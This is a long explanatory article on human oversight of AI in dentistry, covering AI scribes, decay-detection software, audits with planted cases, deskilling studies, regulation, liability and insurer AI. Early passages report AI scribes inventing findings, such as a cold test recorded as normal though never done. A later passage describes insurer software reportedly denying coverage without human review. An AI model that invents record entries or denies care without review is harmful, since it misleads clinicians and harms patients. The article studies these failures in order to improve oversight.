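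A draft can also include a finding the dentist never made. For example, the dentist says, "I'll test this one with cold," and the draft records a normal response. Medical clinics have seen similar errors. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, heart specialists describe a draft that advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only talked about their cancer history. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a test on simulated medication histories in which the software recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". Once a dentist approves an invented finding, it looks the same as a real one, and a language model that later drafts a treatment plan from the record will treat it as fact.

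The best estimate of how often this happens also comes from medicine. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences. The AI had invented 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and left out 3.45% of those in the transcripts. According to O'Kane and colleagues, 44% of the invented sentences and 16.7% of the omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or care.

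If a dentist sees 20 patients a day, with 100 sentences in each conversation and 20 in each note, then at those rates the day's notes would contain about six invented sentences, two or three of them serious. They would also leave out about 69 statements, 11 or 12 of them serious. The study's rates are averages across 18 experimental set-ups, so a given product could do much better or worse.

Dentists' own notes are also often incomplete. In a direct comparison cited by O'Kane and colleagues, AI left out less than clinicians did but added more unnecessary or false material. An AI scribe could therefore still improve the record if the dentist removes anything it made up.

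Review does remove many errors. In another study they cite, it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch because the dentist has to notice what isn't on the page. It should help to read the draft before the next patient, while the conversation is fresh, and to check it for symptoms, allergies, medicines, tooth numbers, the result of each test and every "no" or "not". Nobody seems to have tested a checklist like this in dentistry.

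Checking drafts takes time. In one simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, which would come to 90 minutes over 20 patients. A dentist who bought the software to save time will be tempted to approve drafts unread. According to the dental news report *AI scribes guidance*, the UK regulator doesn't class tools that only draft notes as medical devices, but clinicians remain responsible for checking the output before they use it in a patient's care. Some products automatically delete the recording of the appointment, so a dentist who notices a gap in the notes a month later may have nothing to check them against.

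## What a practice must do to keep oversight working

Someone in a dental practice has to count the software's errors across patients, because a dentist who reviews one patient at a time can't tell how often it is wrong overall. According to Sánchez, for example, hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had used the alerts without recognising how poor they were, because each doctor saw only one alert at a time.

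*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed guidance on this work from five radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Most of it suits dentistry, although a small practice will have to simplify it.

### From choosing the software to switching it off

The practice first writes down what it wants the software to do, for example "a second check for decay between adults' back teeth, after the dentist has read the bitewings". This rules out unsuitable products, such as one tested only on adults when most of the practice's patients are children. It also gives the practice something to measure later.

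Someone then checks whether the sensors, patients and amount of decay in the manufacturer's test were similar to the practice's own. Brady and colleagues would trust the published accuracy only if they were. For each likely error, they suggest asking how often it will happen, whether anyone will notice it, whether they will correct it and how much harm it will do if they don't. By these criteria, a missed lesion in the dentine is more worrying than cervical burnout marked as decay, because the dentist at least sees the mark. An ADA technical report also calls for external validation of dental AI, according to ADA News' *ADA technical report calls for external validation of AI algorithms in dentistry* (2024).

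The practice should next test the software on its own old X-rays. Teeth that a dentist later opened or separated give the most reliable evidence of whether decay was present, but they leave out any decay that nobody noticed. Two dentists should therefore also label a random selection of images without seeing the software's marks. If one surface in a hundred is decayed, the practice needs about 180 bitewings to get 40 decayed surfaces. If the software finds 30 of the 40, its sensitivity is 75%, with an uncertainty range of about 60% to 86%. A test this small can reveal a serious problem but can't show which of two good products is better. The practice should also count how many of the 30 its dentists had missed, since the software adds little if it finds only what they find anyway.

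Some products let the practice change the threshold. Suppose that at the standard setting the software finds 30 of the 40 lesions and makes 20 false marks, and at a more sensitive setting it finds 34 and makes 60 false marks. The second setting adds ten false marks for each extra lesion found, which may be acceptable if the dentists check marks carefully and rarely drill early decay. The practice should choose the setting on half of the images and confirm it on the other half, because a setting usually performs better on the images used to choose it than on others.

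Staff, including anyone who joins later, then need training before they use the software with patients. The training can use mistakes the software made on the practice's own X-rays during the local test. The other checks are still necessary, since the physicians described earlier had been trained in AI and still followed wrong advice.

Once the software is in use, dentists should log its serious errors. A useful entry includes the software version, the sensor, the tooth, what the software showed and how the dentist found out it was wrong. Dentists should also log images the software failed to process, because these failures can be an early sign of a technical fault. The manufacturer should name a person to receive error reports.

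An update alone can change the results. Brady and colleagues describe a breast screening product whose update substantially changed the share of women called back, so its users had to reset the threshold. A dental practice can save its local test images and run them again after each update. A new sensor needs new test images, because images from the old sensor can't reveal a problem with the new one. The societies recommend retesting at least once a year in any case. Between tests, a practice can count the marks per patient each month and investigate any jump.

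The practice should decide in advance what would make it stop using the software. For instance, if the software found 30 of 40 lesions in a set of images before an update but only 22 in the same images afterwards, the practice should switch it off until the manufacturer has fixed the problem. The plan should also cover who tells the staff and how they will work without the software.

The table gives one workable way to divide these jobs.

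| Task | Small practice | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tool and state its use | Owner | Clinical director and a panel of dentists |
| Read the evidence | Owner or another dentist | Oral radiologist or clinical lead |
| Test on local images | Two dentists, one from another practice if necessary | Central team, with images from every make of sensor |
| Set the threshold | Owner | Clinical panel |
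| Train staff | A dentist named as AI lead | Training team and a lead at each site |
| Log errors | Every dentist, with a monthly review by the lead | Every dentist, with a central team that pools the reports |
| Retest after changes | AI lead | Central team, at one site before the others if possible |
| Stop use | Any dentist for their own patients, the owner for everyone | Any dentist for their own patients, the clinical director for the group |

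In a large group, managers with sales targets shouldn't set the threshold, because a lower one produces more marks to sell treatment from.

### An audit of 60 patients

The local test measures the software, but patients depend on what the dentist decides after seeing its output. An audit checks those decisions.

Suppose a practice takes bitewings of 800 patients a year. The AI lead picks 60 of them at random. A second dentist reads their images without seeing the AI's marks or the first dentist's findings, then compares the result with the chart. The audit finds no serious errors, which the practice defines as overlooked decay in the dentine or a filling that the records don't justify.

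This doesn't mean the error rate is zero. If serious errors affect a share p of patients, the chance that n randomly chosen patients are all free of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true rate of 2%, the practice would still have a 30% chance of a clean audit of 60 patients. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Patients checked, no serious errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
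|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

The 60 clean cases therefore rule out only rates above about 5%, and 5% of this practice's patients would be 40 people a year. If the audit had found one serious error, that limit would be about 8%.

The rule also assumes that the second dentist spots every serious error. If they spot only a share q of these errors, the bound becomes 3/(qn). General dentists in the Amsterdam study found 72% of the decayed surfaces without AI. At that rate, the bound for 60 clean cases rises from 5% to about 7%.

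The sample has to include patients whose X-rays the software left unmarked. Suppose it marked nothing in 300 of the 800 patients, and the dentists overlooked dentine decay in 15 of those 300. An audit of only marked images would find none of the 15. A random sample of 60 would include about 22 unmarked patients, and even if none of them had overlooked decay, the upper bound on the rate in that group would still be about 13%. To rule out a rate above 5% there, the practice would have to check 60 unmarked patients. The second dentist also has to read the unmarked surfaces on marked images.

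### Why agreement doesn't measure oversight

It is much easier to count how often dentists agree with the software, but that count is a poor measure of how well they check it. Suppose the software makes 100 marks, 90 of them correct, and three dentists review them.

| What the dentist does | Agreement | Wrong marks rejected (of 10) | Right marks rejected (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |
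| Rejects exactly the wrong marks | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects ten marks at random | 90% | 1 on average | 9 on average |

The best and the worst of these reviewers have the same agreement rate. Near-total agreement is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the software is very good or that nobody is checking it. Counting every surface makes the rate even less useful, because most surfaces are healthy and unmarked. In the earlier Overjet example, a dentist who charted no decay would still agree with the software on 9,153 of 10,000 surfaces, or 91.5%.

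Sánchez proposes the rate at which dentists disagree with the AI as a possible safety indicator but stresses that nobody has validated it. A change in a dentist's rate may be more useful than the rate itself. If a dentist rejected 15% of the AI's marks last year and rejects 1% this year, with the same software and similar patients, the AI lead should find out why.

Brady and colleagues suggest monitoring the software by comparing its output with radiologists' final reports. But if a radiologist follows the software's mistakes, this comparison makes the software look accurate. Comparing its output with findings the dentist recorded before seeing the software's marks would largely avoid this problem.

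### Planted cases and blind rereads

A better measure of oversight is how often dentists correct the software when it's wrong. Measuring this requires cases with known answers. The AI lead can plant such cases among a dentist's reading, using anonymised X-rays in a training folder so that no false finding enters a patient's record. Some should show a false mark and others real decay that the software missed. Mistakes the software made in the local test are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. Dentists should know the scheme exists, but not which cases are planted.

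Each dentist will see only a few planted errors, so the results are better for feedback than for ranking staff. A dentist who catches all ten planted errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 26%.

In a blind reread, the dentist or a colleague reads some X-rays again a few weeks later without seeing the software's marks or the original findings. If the reread finds lesions that the first reading missed on surfaces the software left unmarked, the dentist may have relied too much on the software. Dentists' readings also vary without AI, so the practice should include, for comparison, some images that the dentist first read without the software.

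Dental studies have used something close to both methods. Glick's experiment included a mislabelled tooth, and the Amsterdam and Envista studies included repeat readings. None of these studies tested whether regular planted cases or rereads improve supervision in a working practice.

### Can dentists lose the skill?

Switching the software off is a safe fallback only if the dentists can still read X-rays well without it. The main evidence that doctors can lose this kind of skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which introduced AI in late 2021 to help find adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer). The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others.

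The researchers looked back at colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before the change and 648 from the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. This 6-point fall had an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Other explanations are possible. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months,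 and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

Other results in the paper call for caution. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, still below the earlier rate without AI. Trials generally show that AI raises detection, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed too. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

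Later research hasn't confirmed the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
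|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI, but the study found no lasting gain.

The Norwegian study isn't an exact replication of the Polish one, because its doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. Some of the less experienced doctors also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period, and ordinary learning over two years could have hidden a small loss.

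*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors who already found many adenomas continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. As in Norway, general improvement over the years could have masked some loss of skill.

Skill loss is therefore unproven but worth guarding against, and none of these studies involved dentists. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

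A dentist who reads each X-ray before switching on the AI's marks gets some practice at reading unaided every day. It may not be enough, because people may search less carefully when they know help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers found less when they expected AI support. Some practice should therefore use old X-rays with known answers and no AI marks.

### Never learning it

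An experienced dentist who is out of practice at reading images without AI may recover the skill by practising, but a student who has always had the AI's marks on the screen has to learn it from the start. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that trainees taught only with AI may never learn to recognise its mistakes. That warning is about ultrasound, where the review found no direct evidence of skill loss.

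Training with AI doesn't necessarily have this effect. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later independent work of doctors trained with and without AI. They reported better quality measures for those trained with AI, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

For *Perceptions of dental students on the integration of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suri, Gohel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 third-year students at the University of Florida after a laboratory session with Overjet's training module. Most (89.4%) thought AI improved their ability to find decay, but only 16.7% thought the curriculum prepared them to use it with patients. Only 24.2% rated their teachers as knowledgeable and supportive about AI, although few teachers had access to the software at the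 time. The school has since given all its teachers access.

The paper also reports that 81.8% of students were aware that AI might hinder their skills. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper elsewhere seems to treat answers to the same question as a sign that students thought AI improved their skills.

A dental school could test whether students can read an X-ray alone by teaching one group with AI and another without it, then giving both groups new X-rays without the software's marks. The school can't judge this from students' opinions. For everyday teaching, it seems sensible to have students commit to their own findings before they see the software's, and to include unaided reading in their exams.

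### Time, and the freedom to disagree

All of this takes time away from patients. At the 87 seconds per bitewing that Castner and colleagues measured without AI, reading four bitewings for each of 60 patients takes almost six hours, not counting the time needed to compare the findings with the charts. A small practice could instead check 15 patients every three months, with about an hour and a half of reading each time. It can combine the four results only if the software and equipment stay the same all year. Unless the practice blocks out this time and pays for it, appointments will probably displace the audit.

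Dentists also have to be free to reject the software's output. They may already worry about being blamed if they overrule it, and a practice can add to that pressure without meaning to. If dentists have to write a reason only when they reject a mark, accepting it becomes the easier choice, so accepted marks that lead to treatment should need a reason too. Managers shouldn't use agreement rates in appraisals or pay, and dentists shouldn't be penalized for reporting errors, or they will soon stop reporting them.

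The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former members of the armed forces, is working on some of these problems. *Trust, Technology, and Transformation* (Bolanos, 2026) reports on the VA's second international symposium on AI in dentistry, held on 18 September 2026 with a peak attendance of 403. Speakers warned about deskilling and urged clinicians to review AI output actively and keep building the skills to judge findings independently. The programme included a panel on skill retention. The VA also offers a training series and has an education and research hub for dental AI in Los Angeles.

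In polls at the event, the share of attendees confident in their knowledge of AI rose from 22% to 52%, but greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean greater skill. Bolanos doesn't mention protected time for audits or a rule that protects dentists who disagree with the software. Without those, dentists may have little chance to use what they learn.

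## Who answers for the decision in law and professional rules

Some patients will come to harm even when a practice supervises its software well, and outside bodies then decide who is responsible. Medical device law covers the uses for which a company may sell its software, and licensing law covers who may diagnose. Negligence and product liability law determine who pays for an injury, and insurance law limits when an insurer may refuse to pay for treatment.

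Approval under one set of rules doesn't satisfy the others. FDA clearance for software that marks decay doesn't license the software to diagnose, prevent a patient from suing a dentist who relies on it, or require an insurer to pay for the filling.

### What FDA clearance permits

Most dental AI reaches the US market through the FDA's 510(k) process. The manufacturer chooses a device that is legally on sale, called the predicate, and argues that its product is substantially equivalent. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and test data show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate. Perry and colleagues note that virtually all cleared dental AI is in Class II, the FDA's middle category of risk.

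Under its rules for software that marks medical images, the FDA asks for evidence that the software improves readers' performance as intended, but most dental products still lack independent studies. Manufacturers don't have to show that their software improves patients' dental health.

The FDA clears a product only for its stated use. According to its summary for Overjet Caries Assist, the software is "not intended as a replacement for a complete dentist's review". Overjet would need new authorisation to market the same software for sending patients home without that review, and it could not rely on a predicate device that leaves the decision to a dentist.

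This wording restricts the company more than the dentist. The FDA doesn't generally regulate how clinicians practise, so a dentist who accepts every mark without looking probably breaks no FDA rule. But they would be ignoring the manufacturer's instructions, and a patient's lawyer could use that against them.

Software that gives written advice can fall outside device law. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images, it must work with medical information, and it must advise a health professional rather than a patient. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

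Dental X-ray software does not meet the condition on images. A product that suggests antibiotics to dentists from typed symptoms could qualify, but only if the dentist can see the basis for each suggestion. In the antibiotic test described earlier, fewer than half of the chatbots' English answers cited any source, so a product that cited sources as rarely might not meet this condition.

The FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the exemption's other conditions. That makes the dentist's check more important, because the FDA will not have reviewed such a product before it goes on sale.

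### Who may diagnose in the United States

Each state has a dental practice act that limits dentistry to licensed people. California's, for example, defines dentistry to include diagnosing diseases of the teeth, gums and jaws. Some states also let hygienists make limited diagnoses. Software can't hold a licence, so a licensed person generally has to make the diagnosis, whatever the FDA has cleared the software to do. These laws are much less specific about how carefully that person must check the software's output.

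States are starting to write more specific rules. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) cites a count of 115 AI-related measures that legislatures in 30 states passed this year, with human oversight in health care among the most common subjects. A California law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians using clinical AI keep their independent judgment. California's health code usually defines "health facility" as a place that admits patients for at least 24 hours, so the law may not apply to an ordinary dental practice.

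The ADA is a membership association and can't license or discipline dentists. According to ADA News' *ADA responds to HHS request for information on AI adoption in dentistry*, the association wrote to the US Department of Health and Human Services on 20 February 2026 to ask for stronger accountability for vendors, so that dentists can rely on them to deliver secure systems that comply with the rules. It also asked for a standard definition of "Non-Medical Devices", because inconsistent definitions leave practices unsure about liability and patient consent. The article mentions no rule on how dentists should supervise AI.

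The ADA also publishes technical standards. ADA's *Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry* describes the first US standard on dental AI, which covers how to label and collect X-rays for testing software. A separate technical report proposes a test set with known diagnoses, held by a third party that doesn't make AI. Buyers and regulators could then compare products on the same images. The test set could also help a court decide whether a dentist had good reason to trust a product.

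The ADA's House of Delegates, which sets the association's policy, met in October 2026. Versaci (2026), in *Karin Irani, D.D.S., J.D., voted ADA president-elect*, reports a vote on 12 October for the association's next leader. None of the headlines ADA News ran around the meeting mentions a new AI policy, though the House may still have adopted one.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, has been more explicit. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision maker, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. The AMA will also press for regular audits of AI-driven clinical review tools. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that a significant change to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines could trigger an audit,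 in addition to a full review every year. These policies do not bind physicians or dentists, but a dental practice needs to retest its own software after much the same changes.

### What the EU will ask of manufacturers and practices

The EU's AI Act goes further than US law by setting out what human oversight should involve. Article 14 requires manufacturers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 sets duties for organisations that use these systems ("deployers"), which would include dental practices. The last column of the table suggests what each duty could mean for software that reads bitewings.

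| Who has the duty | What the Act asks | Possible meaning for bitewing software |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Overseers can understand the system's limits and notice when it goes wrong | Report accuracy by depth of decay, and label overlaps "not assessed" |
| Manufacturer | Overseers stay aware of automation bias | Hide the marks until the dentist has entered some findings |
| Manufacturer | Overseers can ignore, override or stop the system | Make rejecting a mark as easy as accepting it |
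| Practice | Give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | Protect time for review, and let dentists reject marks without penalty |
| Practice | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents | Log errors, and stop using the software if it becomes unsafe |
| Practice | Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them | Check that the vendor doesn't delete them sooner |

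Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, but it doesn't require a clinician to review every case. A service in which dentists only monitor the software might therefore comply with the Act, although national licensing law could still forbid it.

AI that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. The EU's device rules require this assessment for most software whose output clinicians use to diagnose or choose treatment, so a program that marks decay or root-tip lesions would normally count as high-risk. Booking software wouldn't, nor would a scribe that only drafts notes.

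These duties don't apply to dental devices yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start date for AI in medical devices and other regulated products to 2 August 2028. Products already on sale by then are exempt unless the manufacturer later changes their design significantly, so a practice could be using exempt software for years.

The duties could also change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply to them directly.

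### What UK regulators expect

The GDC's *Standards for the Dental Team* dates from 2013 and doesn't deal with AI specifically, but several of its rules apply. Dental professionals must obtain valid consent, keep accurate records and work within their knowledge and skills. They must also put patients' interests before those of any business, even when an employer wants a filling for every mark the AI makes. Dentists make most diagnoses, although hygienists and therapists can diagnose within their scope of practice.

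UK health regulators have pledged to agree joint principles on AI, which may make these general duties more specific. The BDA already tells its members that the dental professional, not the AI provider, is accountable if AI advice proves inaccurate. This is a fair warning about professional discipline, since the GDC regulates people and not software companies, but a company could still owe a patient compensation.

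The medicines regulator (the MHRA) has worked with NHS England on when note-taking software counts as a medical device. *AI scribes guidance* reports that writing summaries, drafting referral letters and suggesting clinical codes don't make a product a medical device if a clinician reviews the results. A product is a medical device if it is intended to support diagnosis or treatment, or if it acts automatically without that review.

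One added feature can change a product's legal status. A scribe that writes "pain with cold drinks for two weeks" is only recording what the patient said. If an update adds "probable irreversible pulpitis, consider root canal treatment", the software is supporting a diagnosis. Before switching on such a feature, the practice should ask the vendor whether the product has the right approval.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed

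To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that the dentist owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent dentist and so caused them harm. AI mainly complicates the question of what a competent dentist would have done. Dentists can face a claim for following the software or for ignoring it.

| What the software did | What the dentist did | Possible harm | What the patient could argue |
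|---|---|---|---|
| Marked a healthy tooth | Filled it | Needless loss of tooth tissue | The dentist should have examined the tooth |
| Marked real decay | Dismissed the mark | The decay reached the pulp | The dentist had a warning on the screen |
| Left real decay unmarked | Overlooked it too | The decay reached the pulp | The dentist should have read the whole X-ray |

Dismissing a correct mark may be the hardest of these to defend, because the saved image shows exactly what the dentist saw. A dentist who recorded that the shadow hadn't changed in four years and arranged another X-ray is in a much better position than one who wrote nothing. A mistake isn't negligent in itself, since a careful dentist can reasonably decide to wait and still be wrong.

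A dentist might eventually face a claim for not using AI. Perry and colleagues imagine a dentist who reads bitewings without AI, and a patient who returns months later in pain from decay that was faintly visible. They compare this with *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 case in which the Washington Supreme Court held an ophthalmologist liable for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma. The profession didn't routinely test people that young, but the court decided that reasonable care required the simple, accurate test anyway.

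The comparison is weak for now. Courts in other states have seldom followed *Helling*, and dental AI is not yet the kind of test the *Helling* court described. Dentists in the Amsterdam study found less early decay with AI. In ADEPT, dentists using AI wrongly marked healthy surfaces at about four times the rate of those without it. A dentist can therefore still give good reasons for not using a particular product. Perry and colleagues themselves say that no legal precedent has made AI a required part of dental care. That could change if a product consistently helps dentists find disease that needs treatment.

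Others besides the dentist can be liable. An employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence (vicarious liability). A patient can also sue the manufacturer over a defective product, but US courts haven't agreed on when software counts as a product. A manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient, under the learned intermediary doctrine. If a company warned dentists that its software misses decay beside fillings, the company could argue that the dentist should have looked there.

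FDA clearance gives the manufacturer only limited protection from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed state-law injury claims over a device cleared through the FDA's 510(k) process, partly because clearance is based more on equivalence to an older device than on safety.

The EU is making it easier to claim against manufacturers. Its new product liability directive treats software as a product, and it covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Patients won't have to prove that the company was careless, but they will generally still have to show that a defect caused their injury.

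Proving that the software is defective can be difficult when everyone knows it makes mistakes. Overjet's product missed about 23% of the decay in its own FDA test, so one missed lesion doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. A patient would have a stronger case if an update had made the software less accurate than its published figures, or if the company had hidden a known weakness.

Contracts can shift the cost again. In an indemnification clause, one party agrees to cover the other's losses, so a practice could have to pay its vendor's legal bills. Some malpractice policies may not cover harm from AI tools. The owner should check the contract and the policy before buying.

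No court appears to have published a decision that settles who is liable for harm from dental AI. Perry and colleagues describe dental case law as sparse and cite a systematic review that found no agreed legal framework for diagnostic AI in general. Many malpractice claims end in a settlement, which sets no precedent.

### What mock jurors thought

With so few cases, the best-known evidence on how jurors might react is an experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They asked 2,000 US adults to read one of four versions of a story in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected its advice. In every version, the physician's decision harmed the patient. The participants then judged the physician's liability.

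Physicians who accepted the AI's advice to give standard care faced less liability than those who rejected it, but physicians who rejected advice to give non-standard care and gave standard treatment instead gained no similar protection.

The first result isn't purely about AI, because a physician who rejected standard advice also gave unusual treatment. The second is more worrying for supervision, because participants didn't clearly reward physicians for overruling unusual advice and giving the accepted treatment, which is what a supervisor should do.

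Perry and colleagues write that rejecting the advice gave no protection even when the physician's judgment proved correct, but the experiment didn't test that because the patient always came to harm. They also rightly note that the participants weren't jurors in a real case and that a short story can't reproduce expert testimony or a judge's instructions. In addition, the experiment was about a physician choosing a treatment. A dentist who dismisses a mark as cervical burnout can show the jury the X-ray and explain why, which might well be more persuasive.

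### When an insurer's AI says no

An insurer can in effect overrule a treatment decision by refusing to pay for it. On the website Dentistry33, the dentists Rubin and Ricci discuss insurers that use AI to measure the distance from the edge of the enamel to the crest of the jawbone. Ricci says that if the distance is below a preset threshold, the software automatically denies coverage for a deep cleaning, without anyone looking at the X-rays or pocket depths. He gives no data, so his account doesn't show how common this is.

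If an insurer did work this way, it would make the same mistake as a dentist who treats every mark. Bone level mostly reflects past disease. A patient with deep, bleeding pockets but little bone loss so far could be refused treatment they need, while someone whose disease stopped years ago could easily pass the test.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, restricts this kind of automated refusal. AI can't deny, delay or change care on the grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, has to make that decision. Any AI the insurer uses must also use the patient's own clinical history, not only data about groups of patients.

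The law covers dental plans because it expressly includes specialised health plans, the category in which California regulates dental coverage. A dentist can act as the competent professional. But the law has two large gaps. Federal law generally stops states from regulating plans that employers fund themselves. California's law also covers only decisions about medical necessity, so software could still refuse a claim because the patient had reached a yearly spending limit or the policy excluded the treatment.

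Eight states passed laws in 2026 that limit insurers' ability to rely solely on AI when they deny or reduce coverage, according to KFF. Whether each law covers dental plans depends on how it defines a health insurer.

The AMA's June policies take a similar position on medical coverage, opposing autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for a physician's review. TechTarget reports that 61% of physicians in a 2025 AMA survey were alarmed by insurers' growing use of AI to decide whether to approve treatment in advance.

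Even when a human must make the decision, a reviewer who sees the software's refusal first and has a minute for each claim can fall into automation bias, just as a dentist can. Regulators could test insurers' reviewers with planted claims that the software has wrongly refused, the same method suggested for practices. Dentists can help by sending the probing chart and the reasons for treatment with the X-ray. If the insurer still refuses, the dentist should tell the patient what treatment they need and how to appeal, because a refusal to pay doesn't change the diagnosis.

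### Does liability make dentists check more carefully?

The usual argument for holding dentists liable is that people take more care when they pay for their mistakes. Liability has this effect only if the threat is large enough for dentists to notice and they can do something about the error.

The financial incentive may be tiny. Suppose that searching the unmarked surfaces takes two minutes, which costs the practice $10, and prevents a harmful miss in one patient in 50. If one such miss in 1,000 leads to a claim costing $30,000, the search saves the practice an average of

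1/50 × 1/1,000 × $30,000 = $0.60 per patient

The search would pay for itself only if about one miss in 60 led to a claim. These figures are invented, and malpractice insurance would weaken the incentive further. Professional standards, reputation and conscience probably do more than the fear of damages to make dentists check.

Liability can also encourage the wrong kind of caution. Two radiologists in the brain scan experiment said legal worries led them to follow up marks they doubted. The mock-juror study gives dentists some reason to believe that rejecting a mark is riskier than accepting it. If they do believe this, they may agree with the software more often without checking it any better, which could lead to more unnecessary fillings for early decay.

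Nobody seems to have tested whether changing liability rules affects how dentists review AI output. It's reasonable to hold a dentist responsible for skipping an examination that would have shown a tooth was healthy. But if the practice allows no time for review, or the manufacturer conceals a fault, blaming the dentist won't fix the cause.

In October 2026, the AMA proposed two frameworks for dividing responsibility for clinical AI. The first covers AI that performs clinical functions and assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The second, released later that month, deals specifically with liability, and the AMA presented it as a call for clear accountability. It splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health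 systems and also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

In dentistry, this approach would make the manufacturer answer for an update that lowered accuracy without warning. A dental group would answer for sales targets that penalize dentists for rejecting the AI's marks, and the dentist would answer for drilling without examining the tooth. Several of them could share the blame for the same filling.

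On 9 November the AMA's delegates went further and voted to seek laws that protect physicians who decide against using an AI tool or overrule its advice, and that make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable for defective products, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from both changes.

A similar law for dentists could remove some of the pressure to agree with the software. But if it protected every rejection, it would also cover a dentist who dismissed a correct mark without looking at the X-ray. Limiting protection to dentists who examined the finding and recorded a clinical reason for rejecting it would let them disagree with the software while still giving them a reason to check.

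## The case for less supervision

Asking dentists to review the AI's output makes sense only if their review makes the output safer. That depends on how good the software and the dentist are, and on whether the patient has a dentist.

### Why review might not be worth it

Dentists who review the software's output will let some of its errors through and will also change some outputs that were right. They disagree with each other about the same X-rays, and general dentists in the Amsterdam study missed more than a quarter of the decay when they read alone.

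Review also takes time that a dentist could spend treating patients. At the nine minutes estimated earlier for a set of four bitewings, reviewing 20 sets takes three hours.

Many people have no dentist to review an AI's output. Iglesias-Pérez and colleagues report that about 2.5 billion people have untreated decay in their permanent teeth, while only 1.4% of the world's dental workforce serves low-income countries. Late detection can also be fatal. In US data, survival from oral cancer falls from 86.3% when the cancer is localised to 40.4% when it has spread to distant parts of the body. If a dentist has to review every case, people without a dentist may get no screening.

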